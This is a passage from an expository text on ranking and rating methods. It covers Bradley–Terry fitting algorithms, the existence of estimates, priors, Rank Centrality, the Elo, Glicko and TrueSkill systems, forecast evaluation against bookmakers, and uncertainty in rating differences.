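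| Round | Zermelo: A, B, C | Newman: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421, 0.121, −0.542 | 0.626, 0.115, −0.741 |
| 2 | 0.594, 0.100, −0.695 | 0.773, −0.014, −0.759 |
| 3 | 0.673, 0.062, −0.735 | 0.754, 0.002, −0.756 |
| Final answer | 0.756, 0, −0.756 | 0.756, 0, −0.756 |

After three rounds Newman's scores are within 0.002 of the answer. Zermelo's method takes about ten rounds to get that close.

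In larger problems the gap can be far wider. Newman simulated 1,000 players and 50,000 games, and ran each method until every player's chance of beating an average opponent was correct to within one in a million. Zermelo's method took 1,270 rounds on average and the new one took 12. The gain varied on real data: for 9,097 photographs that people had compared in pairs to judge who looked older, the number of rounds fell from 911 to 22, but for plays in American football it fell only from 49 to 15. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) extends the idea to contests with more than two players and reports that the extended method needs roughly 5 to 400 times fewer rounds than the older one.

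Other methods reach the same scores. Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the likelihood as well as its slope, is usually the fastest for a small league, but the work in each step grows with the cube of the number of contestants. Gradient ascent changes each contestant's score by a small multiple of their actual wins minus their expected wins. The Elo system applies much the same correction after each game.

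### Updating all the scores at once

Newman proved that the new method always reaches the maximum, if there is one, because every update raises the likelihood until the scores stop changing. The proof assumes that the strengths are updated one at a time. A programmer might prefer to calculate all the new strengths from the old ones in a single operation. This is safe with Zermelo's method, but Han, Lu and Xu (2026) showed in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that it may not be with Newman's.

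An example with two players shows why. Suppose A has won three games against B and lost one, so the correct ratio of their strengths is 3. Newman's update sets A's strength to three times B's, and B's strength to a third of A's. If both start at 1 and are updated together, A becomes 3 and B becomes 1/3, a ratio of 9. In the next round, A becomes 3 × 1/3 = 1 and B becomes 3/3 = 1, so the ratio keeps alternating between 1 and 9. If A is updated first, B's update uses A's new strength and gives 3/3 = 1, so the ratio is correct after one round.

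The same trouble can arise whenever the comparison graph is bipartite, meaning that the contestants form two groups and every contest is between the groups. Test results have this form if each attempt at a question counts as a match between the student and the question. When Han and colleagues simulated a bipartite graph, the all-at-once version did not converge, while the one-at-a-time version converged much faster than Zermelo's method. In another simulation, 20 contestants were arranged in a ring and each had beaten only the next one around, and the all-at-once version moved away from the answer even when it started close to it.

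Fang and colleagues summarise the finding as a risk of divergence on nearly bipartite graphs, but in the experiments the all-at-once version still converged on them. Each round left 83% of the error from the round before, compared with 13% when the strengths changed one at a time. For contestants of similar strength, the all-at-once version was slower than Zermelo's method, which left about 68%.

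Even the one-at-a-time version slows down when the graph has clusters with few links between them. In the simulations, each round left 71% of the error on clustered graphs and 15% on evenly connected ones. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern in professional tennis results from 1980 to 2024 and attribute it partly to the gap between generations of players.

### When there is no finite answer

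Suppose A had won all eight of its games. Its expected wins would have to equal eight, but they always fall below eight because any finite score leaves A some chance of losing. Raising A's score always makes the results more probable, so its maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. For a winless team, the estimate is minus infinity.

This is fairly common. A team with a 90% chance of winning each game will be unbeaten after eight games 43% of the time. In preference data it is normal, because an answer that appears in only one comparison has either won everything or lost everything.

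A league can also lack a finite set of best-fitting scores when no team is unbeaten. Suppose four first-division clubs have all beaten one another at some point, and so have four second-division clubs, but the first-division clubs have won every match between the divisions. Every club has wins and losses, yet raising all the first-division scores by the same amount always makes the results more probable, however high those scores already are.

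Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the scores are finite, and unique once one fixes the zero, if and only if every way of dividing the contestants into two groups leaves each group with at least one win over the other. Equivalently, there must be a chain of wins from every contestant to every other. In the three-team league, C's single wins over A and B are enough to complete the chains. The comparison graph must therefore be connected even when its links can be followed only from winner to loser.

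Two groups that never meet, like the two national leagues described earlier, also fail Ford's condition, but in that case infinitely many sets of scores fit the results equally well. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that the condition is also awkward because one can check it only after seeing the results. An organiser can ensure that the schedule connects everyone, but can't guarantee that the favourite will lose a game.

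Some results are still usable when the estimates aren't all finite. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* sorts pairs of teams by the chains of wins between them. If chains run in both directions, each team's fitted chance of beating the other lies strictly between 0 and 1. If they run only from the first team to the second, the first team's fitted chance is 1. If there is no chain either way, every chance from 0 to 1 fits equally well. If A is unbeaten, one can therefore set A's games aside and still estimate, for example, that B has a 75% chance of beating C. When an iterative calculation runs out of rounds, the usual reason is that some estimates aren't finite, so it is best to check the chains first.

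Many analysts remove the contestants that cause the trouble. Newman left three of 66 vervet monkeys out of a study of dominance, and an analysis of the 2002 season in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, left out four drivers who had finished last in every race they entered. This makes the calculation possible but discards some of the clearest cases. Those four drivers surely belong near the bottom of the ranking, though we may not know exactly how bad they were.

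### Fictitious games

A better remedy is to add a prior, which is an assumption about the scores made before seeing the results. Newman recommends a prior in which a contestant's chance of beating an average opponent, who has strength 1, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The most probable scores given the prior and the results then replace the maximum likelihood estimates.

This prior is equivalent to adding two fictitious games for each contestant against the average opponent, one won and one lost. Everyone is then connected through the average opponent by both a win and a loss, so Ford's condition always holds. The same iterations as before still work with the extra games added to the data.

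In the three-team league, A now has seven wins from ten games, and its condition becomes $6\sigma(u) + 4\sigma(2u) = 7$. Its score falls from 0.756 to 0.619, its chance of beating B from 68% to 65%, and its chance of beating C from 82% to 78%. If A had won all eight real games, its score would be 1.68 instead of infinity, and its chance of winning would be 89% against B and 94% against C.

Two fictitious games make a large difference to the score of someone who has played only once. A newcomer who has beaten an average opponent now has a record of 2–1, which gives a 67% chance of winning a rematch. The fictitious games matter much less when there is plenty of data. With 400 real games per pair in the original proportions, they would lower A's score only from 0.756 to 0.755.

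The other common remedy is a penalty, which subtracts $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i u_i^2$ from the log-likelihood. The number $\lambda$ controls how strongly the penalty pulls scores towards zero. At the new maximum,

$$\text{actual wins} - \text{expected wins} = \lambda u_i,$$

so the model expects a strong team to win slightly fewer games than it did, and a weak team slightly more. A prior in which scores follow a bell curve centred on zero gives exactly the same estimates. Fang and colleagues note that a comparison of priors by Whelan in 2017 singled out this one and the type based on fictitious games as meeting all four of the criteria he proposed.

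A prior also lets the model compare teams that no results connect. If two national leagues never play each other, they come out about equally strong, because every team's fictitious games are played against the same average opponent. Nothing in a forecast for a match between their champions shows that the comparison between the leagues comes entirely from the prior.

### Rank Centrality

Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, proposed a method that doesn't maximise a likelihood at all. Imagine someone wandering around the comparison graph. At each step they pick one of the current item's opponents at random, and move to it with a probability equal to the share of games it won against the current item. Otherwise they stay put. Since the walk tends to move from losers to winners, it spends more of its time at strong items. The share of time it spends at each item in the long run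 is the estimate of that item's strength. (Items with fewer opponents need some extra chance of staying put, so that the number of opponents doesn't distort the result.)

In the three-team league, a walker at A picks B half the time and moves there with probability ¼, which gives a 1-in-8 chance of moving to B. The chance of moving to C is the same, so the walker leaves A only a quarter of the time. From either B or C, the chance of moving to A is ½ × ¾ = 3/8. In the long run arrivals at A must balance departures, so if $q$ is the share of time spent at A,

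$$\tfrac14\, q = \tfrac38\,(1 - q),$$

which gives $q = 0.6$. The same reasoning gives 0.257 for B and 0.143 for C.

The method works because of a balance that holds exactly when the Bradley–Terry model is true and there is unlimited data. The chance of moving from $i$ to $j$ is then proportional to $s_j/(s_i + s_j)$. If the walker spends time at each item in proportion to its strength, the traffic from $i$ to $j$ is proportional to

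$$s_i \times \frac{s_j}{s_i + s_j}.$$

Swapping $i$ and $j$ leaves this expression unchanged, so the traffic from $i$ to $j$ equals the traffic from $j$ to $i$, and the shares of time do not change.

With real data, the balance is only approximate, and the estimates differ somewhat from maximum likelihood:

| Method | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 68% | 68% | 82% |
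| Rank Centrality | 70% | 64% | 81% |

Rank Centrality gives A a 70% chance against B but gives B only a 64% chance against C, although both records were 3–1. Reversing every result would make A and C trade places and would swap the two percentages. Maximum likelihood treats wins and losses symmetrically, so it gives A the same chance against B as B has against C.

The differences tend to shrink as data accumulate. Negahban and colleagues simulated 400 items and found that the two methods had almost the same error, which fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons per pair. Ranking by share of wins did worse, and some of its error remained however many times each pair met, because the items had faced different opponents. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (2017) shows theoretically that no method can do substantially better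 than Rank Centrality or maximum likelihood with a penalty at picking out the best $K$ items.

Fang and colleagues explain that Rank Centrality is the first step of a longer procedure that ends at the maximum likelihood estimates. After each walk, the procedure adjusts the rates of movement by dividing the number of wins by the sum of the two teams' estimated strengths, then finds the new shares of time. In the three-team league, one such adjustment gives scores of 0.762, 0 and −0.762, very close to the final 0.756.

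The walk has the same difficulty with sparse results. It can never leave an unbeaten item once it reaches one, and it can't cross between groups that never met. Having few results for an item is a problem even when a walk is possible. In the NASCAR data, Rank Centrality ranked P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett first and second out of 83 drivers, though each had entered only one race. Negahban and colleagues suggest a prior here too, which in effect adds an imaginary win to each side of every pair.

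The choice between maximum likelihood and the random walk matters little for a league with a simple table of results. Maximum likelihood is easier to extend because it needs only a formula for the chance of each result. The scores in that formula can include a term for home advantage, or come from a neural network that takes the text of an answer as input. The random walk needs every item to have its own record of wins and losses.

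## How are ratings kept up to date, and how well do they forecast?

The methods in the last section start from a finished table of results, which chess never has. Players improve, age and take breaks, newcomers keep joining, and a chess federation needs a current rating for every player. The Elo system slightly adjusts both players' ratings after each game, and each adjustment is a step towards the maximum likelihood estimates.

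### The Elo update

Suppose A plays B. Let $y$ be 1 if A wins and 0 if A loses, and let $p$ be A's chance of winning under the current scores. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to A's score is, as before, A's actual wins minus A's expected wins, which for this one game is $y - p$. Ordinary gradient ascent would add up these slopes over every game on record before changing any score. Stochastic gradient ascent takes a small step after each game instead:

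$$u_A \leftarrow u_A + \mu(y - p), \qquad u_B \leftarrow u_B - \mu(y - p),$$

where $\mu$ is the size of the step.

Chess ratings use a different scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Since the logarithm of 10 is about 2.30, one unit of score is 400/2.30, or about 174 points. Multiplying everything by 174 turns the step into the familiar Elo rule,

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K(y - p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

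in which $K$ equals $174\mu$.

For example, a player rated 1,500 has a 24% chance of beating one rated 1,700. With $K = 20$, the weaker player gains 20 × 0.76, or about 15 points, for a win, and the opponent loses the same number. The weaker player loses only about 5 points for a defeat. If the 24% is right, these gains and losses cancel out on average, so correct ratings do not tend to rise or fall.

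*New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) shows that this simple rule is exactly a likelihood step only with the logistic curve. With the bell curve, the step has an extra factor that depends on the gap between the players' ratings. Elo's 1978 book used the bell curve without that factor, so the original system only approximated maximum likelihood.

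Elo ratings also depend on the order of the games, unlike the fitted scores in the last section. If two players start at 1,500 with $K = 20$ and each wins one of their two games, the winner of the first finishes at 1,499.4 and the winner of the second at 1,500.6. Recent results count for slightly more, which is sensible if strength changes over time.

### How large should K be?

A large $K$ lets ratings follow real changes quickly but also makes them react more to luck. We can calculate both effects for a player who meets evenly matched opponents.

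Suppose the player is 100 points better than their rating. They will win about 64% of games where the formula gives them a 50% chance, so with $K = 20$ they gain an average of 20 × 0.14, or about 2.8 points per game. Each game closes about 1/35 of the remaining gap. After 35 games, 37% of the original gap remains, and after 70 games, 14%.

Now suppose the rating is already right. Each game still moves it up or down by 10 points, while the pull back towards the right value is only 1/35 of the error. These two forces balance when the error has a standard deviation of about 42 points. In general the lag is about $4 \times 174/K$ games and the variance of the error is about $174K/2$:

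| K | Typical error from luck (points) | Games to close 63% of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 | 69 |
| 20 | 42 | 35 |
| 40 | 59 | 17 |

Chess uses values of $K$ in this range. Even at $K = 10$, the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of about 42 points due to luck. Szczecinski notes that in March 2026 the gaps between neighbouring players in the world's top 20 were all below 20 points.

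A common compromise is to start each player with a large $K$ and reduce it as they play more matches. The news site FiveThirtyEight did this for tennis with $K = 250/(m + 5)^{0.4}$, where $m$ is the number of career matches (Kovalchik, 2016, *Searching for the GOAT of tennis win prediction*). A newcomer's $K$ is 131, and it falls to 39 after 100 matches and 21 after 500. The numbers in such formulas are largely chosen by trial and error. *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* (2025) recommends computing the ratings under many settings and keeping the setting whose pre-match rating gaps best predict the results.

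In the men's world football ranking, $K$ is too small for the number of matches teams play. FIFA, the sport's governing body, adopted an Elo-style system in 2018. Its scale is 1.5 times as wide as the one in chess, and friendlies have a $K$ of only 5 or 10, so a team that played only friendlies would need 100 to 200 matches to correct 63% of an error in its rating. Szczecinski examined 5,719 matches from the system's first six years. By July 2024, 80% of the teams had not played enough matches to correct even 63% of their initial error. The ratings were still spreading out, with strong teams rated too low and weak teams too high.

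### Where the ratings settle

Nobody had proved much about how Elo ratings behave in the long run until 2017, when the mathematician David Aldous showed that they settle into a stable pattern. Two papers that first appeared in 2024 went further. Both papers assume that pairs of players meet at random and that their true strengths never change. The ratings after the next game then depend only on the current ratings and that game, so the ratings form a Markov chain.

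With a fixed $K$, ratings never stop moving, but Cortez and Tossounian (2026) proved in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* that their probability distribution converges exponentially fast to a single long-run distribution, whatever the starting ratings. They also proved that for small $K$ the average error is at most a constant times $\sqrt{K}$. Halving that bound requires cutting $K$ to a quarter, which makes the ratings adjust four times more slowly.

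A rating's long-run average differs slightly from the true rating. If A is the stronger of two players, and A's rating neither rises nor falls on average in the long run, the average forecast must equal A's true chance of winning. But the curve that converts rating leads into forecasts flattens above 50%, so overestimating A's lead by 50 points raises the forecast less than underestimating it by 50 points lowers it. The average lead therefore has to be somewhat too large for the average forecast to be right.

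Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, studied a version of Elo that caps extreme ratings. They proved that each player's average rating over time, after discarding an initial period, comes close to the true rating. With a suitable $K$, the error shrinks with the number of games almost as fast as the best known guarantees for methods that fit all the results at once. The speed depends on how quickly information spreads through the comparison graph. Learning is slower when two groups seldom play each other, and a tournament organiser can speed it up by choosing the match-ups well.

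These results are reassuring about a simple rule, but they apply to players whose strengths never change. If strengths were constant, it would be better to keep lowering $K$ or to fit all the games together. People usually keep $K$ fixed because players' strengths change, and neither paper covers that case.

### Glicko and TrueSkill

Elo stores one number per player, so it cannot distinguish a rating based on 500 games from one based on five. Mark Glickman's Glicko system, from the 1990s, stores a second number, the rating deviation $D$. This is the standard deviation of the estimated rating, so a player with a rating of 1,500 and a deviation of 50 probably has a true rating between 1,400 and 1,600. New players start with a deviation of 350.

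After a single game between A and B, A's rating changes by

$$\frac{q}{1/D_A^2 + 1/d^2}\; g\,(y - p), \qquad \frac{1}{d^2} = q^2 g^2\, p(1 - p),$$

where $q$ is 1/174. The factor $g = 1/\sqrt{1 + 3q^2D_B^2/\pi^2}$ is close to 1 if B's rating is reliable and smaller if it isn't. It also shrinks the rating gap in the formula for $p$, because a 200-point lead means less when one of the ratings is a guess. The quantity $1/d^2$ measures how much information the game provides, and adding it to $1/D_A^2$ gives the inverse square of A's new deviation. (In practice, Glicko processes all the games from a period together.)

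Take the earlier upset, in which a player with 1,500 points beats one with 1,700, and suppose the winner's opponent has a deviation of 50:

| Winner's deviation | Opponent's deviation | Points gained | Winner's new deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 (newcomer) | 50 | 305 | 266 |
| 50 (established) | 50 | 11 | 49.6 |
| 50 (established) | 350 | 7 | 49.8 |

The last row shows the same win against a newcomer whose 1,700 rating is uncertain. Glicko in effect uses a different $K$ for every game. It also increases the deviation of inactive players. If the settings make a deviation of 50 return to 350 after 100 idle periods, 10 idle periods raise it to 120. The player's first results after the break then change their rating more.

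TrueSkill, which Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel of Microsoft published in 2006, applies a similar idea to online games with teams or more than two players. It uses the Thurstone–Mosteller model with uncertain scores, describing each player's skill by a bell curve that starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.3. In this model, a player's performance in a game is their skill plus luck, and a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances. A match is a draw if the performances are close enough.

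When one newcomer beats another, it becomes less probable that the loser is much more skilled than the winner. The exact probability distribution of each player's skill is then no longer a bell curve, so TrueSkill replaces it with the bell curve that has the same mean and standard deviation. If draws are ignored, the winner's mean rises from 25 to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and both standard deviations shrink from 8.3 to 7.2. Leaderboards often show the mean minus three standard deviations, which is zero for a newcomer and keeps players from reaching the top through a few lucky wins.

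### Refitting the past

Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill update ratings in chronological order and never revise earlier updates. Suppose A beats an unknown player in January, and that player spends the rest of the year beating grandmasters. By December it is clear that A's win was impressive, but A still has only the points for beating an unknown.

A model with time-varying scores can. It gives player $i$ a separate score $u_{i,t}$ for each period $t$ and fits all the periods together, with a penalty for sudden jumps:

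$$\ell(u) - \sum_i \sum_t \frac{(u_{i,t+1} - u_{i,t})^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

Here $\ell(u)$ is the log-likelihood of all the games, and $\tau$ sets how much a player's strength usually changes between periods. If $\tau$ is close to zero, each player has nearly the same score throughout, as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If $\tau$ is very large, the scores for each period depend almost entirely on that period's games and become erratic. For values in between, a player's estimated score for June also depends on the results from May and July. Researchers have also represented each score as a smooth function of time, which Fang and colleagues list among the extensions of the model.

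This method is better for historical questions, such as how strong a retired champion was at 25. However, every new result can change every past score, which players would find hard to accept in an official rating. Refitted scores also can't be used to test forecasts fairly, because a refitted score for June already reflects the results from July. A fair test uses only the scores that were available before the match.

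### How to score a forecast

The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of matches in which the player with the higher forecast won. But accuracy treats a 51% forecast and a 99% forecast as the same prediction. Two other measures use the probabilities themselves. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the result that happened, and the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

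$$\text{log loss} = -\big[y \log p + (1 - y)\log(1 - p)\big], \qquad \text{Brier score} = (p - y)^2.$$

Log loss and the Brier score are both averages over many matches, and lower is better. Always forecasting 50% gives a log loss of 0.693 and a Brier score of 0.25. Log loss is the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of matches, so maximum likelihood minimises it on past results. A forecasting test measures it on new ones.

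Suppose the favourite really wins 75% of the time, and three forecasters give the favourite chances of 60%, 75% and 90%:

| Forecast | Log loss if favourite wins | Log loss if favourite loses | Average log loss | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.612 | 0.210 |
| 75% | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.562 | 0.188 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.655 | 0.210 |

All three forecasters have an accuracy of 75% because they all pick the same winner, but the honest one has the best average Brier score and log loss. The timid and overconfident forecasters have the same Brier score, while the overconfident one has a worse log loss. The honest forecaster's log loss is 0.562, and nobody can do better without knowing more about the matches.

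*Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) explains log loss in terms of bookmakers' payouts. If a bookmaker gives the eventual winner a 50% chance, fair odds pay 2.00 for every 1.00 staked. A rival that gave the same winner a 40% chance pays 2.50. The natural logarithm of the ratio between those payouts is 0.22, which equals the difference between the two bookmakers' log losses. A bookmaker whose log loss is 0.04 higher on average therefore pays winners about 4% more.

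Calibration is a separate test of whether, for example, favourites given a 70% chance win about 70% of the time. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still be useless. Someone who gives every home team the same chance, equal to the overall share of home wins, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which home teams are more likely to win.

### Ratings against bookmakers

Bookmakers' odds are the usual standard of comparison, since bookmakers lose money if their forecasts are poor. Their odds include a profit margin, which has to be removed first. For example, odds of 1.80 and 2.10 imply chances of 55.6% and 47.6%, which add up to 103.2%. The simplest correction is to divide both chances by that total, which gives 53.8% and 46.2%.

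Kovalchik tested 11 published methods on 2,395 men's singles matches from the 2014 tennis season. The methods used only results from before each match, usually from the previous 52 weeks. For the bookmakers, Kovalchik averaged the log-odds of seven firms after removing their margins with a more refined method. The calibration figure below is the number of wins that a method forecast for the higher-ranked players, divided by the number they actually won, so a figure below 1 means that it underrated them:

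| Method | Accuracy | Calibration | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookmakers | 72% | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| FiveThirtyEight's Elo, whole careers | 70% | 1.03 | 0.59 |
| FiveThirtyEight's Elo, one year | 67% | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Official rankings only | 67% | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Bradley–Terry, two years | 65% | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Bradley–Terry, one year | 62% | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Elo came closest to the bookmakers. When at least one player was in the top 30, it predicted the winner 75% of the time, compared with 76% for the bookmakers. For other matches, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 67% for the bookmakers, and its accuracy was 59% with a single year of results.

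These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because the higher-ranked player won 68% of the matches. Simply giving the higher-ranked player a 68% chance every time would have produced a log loss of about 0.63. Elo's log loss of 0.59 is about halfway between that and the bookmakers' 0.55, and the Bradley–Terry forecasts were worse than that simple forecast.

Elo uses the same formula as Bradley–Terry, so the weak results of the Bradley–Terry method Kovalchik tested don't show that the formula is bad for tennis. That method, which McHale and Morton proposed in 2011, estimated players' strengths from the games within each match, then used them as if they gave the chance of winning the match. A player who wins 55% of games wins about 70% of best-of-three matches, if the games are independent. The method gave higher-ranked players an average chance of only about 54%, but they won 68%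 of the time. It also used separate strengths for each surface, which left less data for each estimate.

The results are similar in football. In *Using ELO ratings for match result prediction in association football*, Hvattum and Arntzen (2010) used a regression trained on earlier seasons to convert differences in Elo ratings into probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win. They compared two versions of Elo with six other methods. The two methods that used bookmakers' odds forecast significantly better than Elo, and Elo forecast better than the other four.

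More elaborate methods have not changed this ordering much. Clegg and Cartlidge (2025), in *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting*, trained a neural network on the record of who had beaten whom, and tested it on 12,052 men's and women's matches up to October 2025. It picked 65.7% of winners and had a Brier score of 0.214. On its own it did no better than Weighted Elo, which adjusts each update for the share of games won, and it did worse than the odds of the bookmaker Pinnacle. Combining its forecasts with those of Weighted Elo did improve on Weighted Elo alone, so the network had found something that a single rating per player misses. (A later section looks at the cyclic results that it was designed to detect.)

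### What a rating leaves out

A rating is based only on past results. If a tennis player returns from an injury 100 points weaker, then with $K = 20$ their rating will have fallen by only about 25 points after ten matches. A bookmaker can change the odds before the first of those matches, and can also take account of tiredness, the surface, a change of coach, and bets from well-informed customers.

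Football players change teams, so a club's past results may not reflect its current squad. *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions* (2026) compares Elo forecasts for European matches with forecasts based on the market value of each club's squad, as estimated by the website Transfermarkt. An equal mix of the two forecasts had a log loss 0.009 lower than Elo alone, with a 95% interval from 0.018 lower to 0.001 higher. The mix also did better than Elo on the three other measures, but only one of the four improvements was statistically clear. Squad values probably contain some information that past results don't, although the gain is small.

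Adding more information doesn't always improve forecasts. In Kovalchik's tennis data, regressions that included age, height or prize money as well as ranking predicted no better than ranking alone. Presumably, a player's results already reflect much of that information.

*Dynamic Graph-Based Forecasts of Bookmakers' Odds in Professional Tennis* (2025) estimates ratings from bookmakers' odds instead of results, which record who won but not how likely each win was. Ratings based on odds also reflect the bookmakers' knowledge of injuries and any mistakes they make.

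### When the ranking is right but the probabilities are wrong

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) treats ranking players and predicting their results as separate tasks. Multiplying every rating gap by the same factor changes the predicted probabilities but not the ranking or the accuracy, so a system can rank players well and still give poor forecasts.

Errors in the ratings make forecasts too confident even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly true. Many players who appear to lead by 200 points have had good luck, or their opponents have had bad luck, so their real lead is smaller on average and the 76% chance the formula gives them is too high. Szczecinski simulated 30 players and found that forecasts were best when the 400-point scale was widened by 13% for $K = 20$ and by 45% for $K = 60$. Jeff Sonas had earlier found that a scale about 25% wider best fitted chess results. On that scale,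 a 200-point lead gives a 72% chance.

Ratings that have not had time to spread out cause the opposite problem. The rating gaps between national football teams were too small, so Szczecinski had to widen them to get good forecasts.

Draws can do even more damage. Elo counts a draw as half a win, and its formula gives an expected score without saying how often draws occur. Szczecinski shows which model makes the rule an exact likelihood step. If $p$ is the expected score, the chances of a win, a draw and a loss are

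$$p^2, \qquad 2p(1 - p), \qquad (1 - p)^2.$$

This is Davidson's model with $\nu = 2$, and it implies that equal teams draw half of their matches. The share estimated from the FIFA data is about 22%. For matches from November 2022 to July 2024, forecasts from the implied model had a log loss of 0.998, not much better than the 1.099 from giving each of the three results a one-third chance. Szczecinski kept the same ratings but estimated the frequency of draws, the home advantage and the scale from earlier matches, which lowered the log loss to 0.891.

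It is therefore best to treat the conversion from ratings to probabilities as a separate step and to check it on matches not used to estimate it. The same check applies to reward models, as discussed in a later section.

### Learning the curve

Yamasaki (2026) goes further in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* and lets the data determine the shape of the curve. The method first fits scores with the usual logistic curve. It then holds the scores fixed and finds the curve that best matches the win rates, requiring only that a larger lead never means a smaller chance of winning and that A's and B's chances add up to 1. It can then refit the scores to the new curve and repeat the two steps.

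To fit the curve, one sorts the pairs of players by score difference and looks for places where the win rate falls as the difference grows. Suppose score differences of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 have win rates of 60%, 55% and 80%. The first two rates are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 57.5%, and keeps the 80%. Straight lines then connect the points.

Yamasaki tested the model on one season each of English Premier League football, Major League Baseball and men's tennis, hiding some pairs of opponents and forecasting their results from the rest. The ranking of the hidden pairs improved in most cases. For football and baseball, the squared error of the forecasts improved only when the model had few pairs to learn from. For tennis, where only 2,522 of the 104,196 possible pairs among 457 players appeared in the data, it improved over a wider range of training set sizes.

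This is weaker evidence against the logistic curve than it may seem. When data are scarce, the ordinary model tends to produce extreme scores, and Yamasaki attributes much of the improvement there to making the resulting forecasts less extreme. But the comparison was with Bradley–Terry without a prior, and a prior would also have moved those scores closer together. The tennis result may reflect a real error in the logistic curve, but Yamasaki says this is difficult to verify with real data. The tests also involved predicting randomly hidden pairs within a season, which is easier than forecasting future matches.

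Repeating the cycle too many times fits the flexible curve to chance patterns, so Yamasaki chose the number of repetitions by testing each option on held-out data. The curve can also reach exactly 100% if the favourite won every match between the most unequal players in the data. A single upset in a later match of that kind would then make the log loss infinite.

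## How sure can one be of a difference or a rank?

Luck in past results makes some score differences too large and others too small. One can estimate the size of these errors from the schedule and the fitted scores. In the league where A, B and C each played one another four times, A's score was 0.756 and C's was −0.756, a difference of 1.51. If the teams replayed all twelve games, the difference would probably change. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate should contain the true difference about 95% of the time.

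### The information in one pairing

Take two teams that have played each other $m$ times and have no other opponents, and suppose the first wins each game with probability $p$. Its share of wins has a variance of $p(1-p)/m$. To turn an error in the share of wins into an error in the score difference, one divides by the slope of the logistic curve, which is also $p(1-p)$. The variance changes with the square of that slope, so

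$$\text{variance of the score difference} \approx \frac{p(1-p)/m}{[p(1-p)]^2} = \frac{1}{m\,p(1-p)}.$$

Statisticians call $m\,p(1-p)$ the information in those games. For A and C, with four games and a fitted chance of 82%, it is 4 × 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.59. Those four games alone would give a standard error of $1/\sqrt{0.59}$, or 1.30.

### A network of resistors

The games against B also help to estimate A's lead over C, which equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. The estimates of those two leads are independent, so their variances add. Each pairing with B has information of 4 × 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.87 and therefore a variance of 1.15, so the estimate by way of B has a variance of 2.30. This estimate is independent of the direct one, and the best way to combine them is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. The inverse of the combined variance is the sum of these weights, 0.59 + 0.43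 = 1.03 (added before rounding). The combined estimate therefore has a variance of 1/1.03 = 0.97 and a standard error of 0.99.

Electrical resistors follow the same two rules. Resistances add when resistors are connected end to end, and conductances, the inverses of resistances, add when they are side by side. One can therefore replace each link in the comparison graph with a resistor of conductance $m\,p(1-p)$. The variance of a score difference is then approximately the effective resistance between the two items. For networks too tangled for these two rules, Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, give the general definition: send one unit of current in at item $i$, take it out at item $j$, and measure the voltage between them. In matrix form,

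$$R_{ij} = (e_i - e_j)^\top L^{+} (e_i - e_j).$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The matrix $L$ has each item's total conductance on the diagonal and the negative of each link's conductance off the diagonal. We use its pseudo-inverse $L^{+}$ because adding a constant to every score leaves their differences unchanged, so $L$ has no ordinary inverse.

The 95% interval for A's lead over C is 1.51 ± 1.96 × 0.99, or about −0.4 to 3.4. A's chance of beating C could therefore be from 40% to 97%. C might be the better team even though A won six of its eight games and C won two. The eight games involving B provide about as much information on A's lead as three more games between A and C would.

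The same calculation works for teams that have never met. In the four-team league at the start, the effective resistance between B and D is 0.99, so the 95% interval for D's 69% chance of beating B runs from 24% to 94%. Together, the league's 22 games give about as precise an estimate of the difference in strength between B and D as five matches between them would have.

These intervals are rough with so few games, because the formula relies on a bell-curve approximation and uses estimated rather than true win probabilities. They also account only for luck in the results, so the true uncertainty is larger if one score per team describes the league poorly.

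### How many games does it take?

Each game adds $p(1-p)$ to the conductance, which is highest when the teams are level:

| Favourite's chance | Information per game | Games for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 533 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 1,111 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 10,101 |

One-sided games can quickly show who is better, but they give little information about the size of the gap. A 20–0 record leaves almost no doubt about which player is better. But a player with a 90% chance of winning each game would achieve that record 12% of the time, and one with a 99.9% chance would achieve it nearly always, even though their scores differ by 4.7 points.

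After 400 games between level players, the standard error of their estimated rating difference is 0.1 in log-odds, or 17 Elo points. This is too large to reliably separate two neighbours in the world's top 20, whose ratings differ by less than 20 points. Reducing the standard error to 5 Elo points would take about 4,800 games.

The two players need not play those games against each other. Han and colleagues show that in a well-connected schedule where no pair meets more than once, resistance depends mainly on how many games each of the two has played. If all the games are fairly even, the variance is roughly

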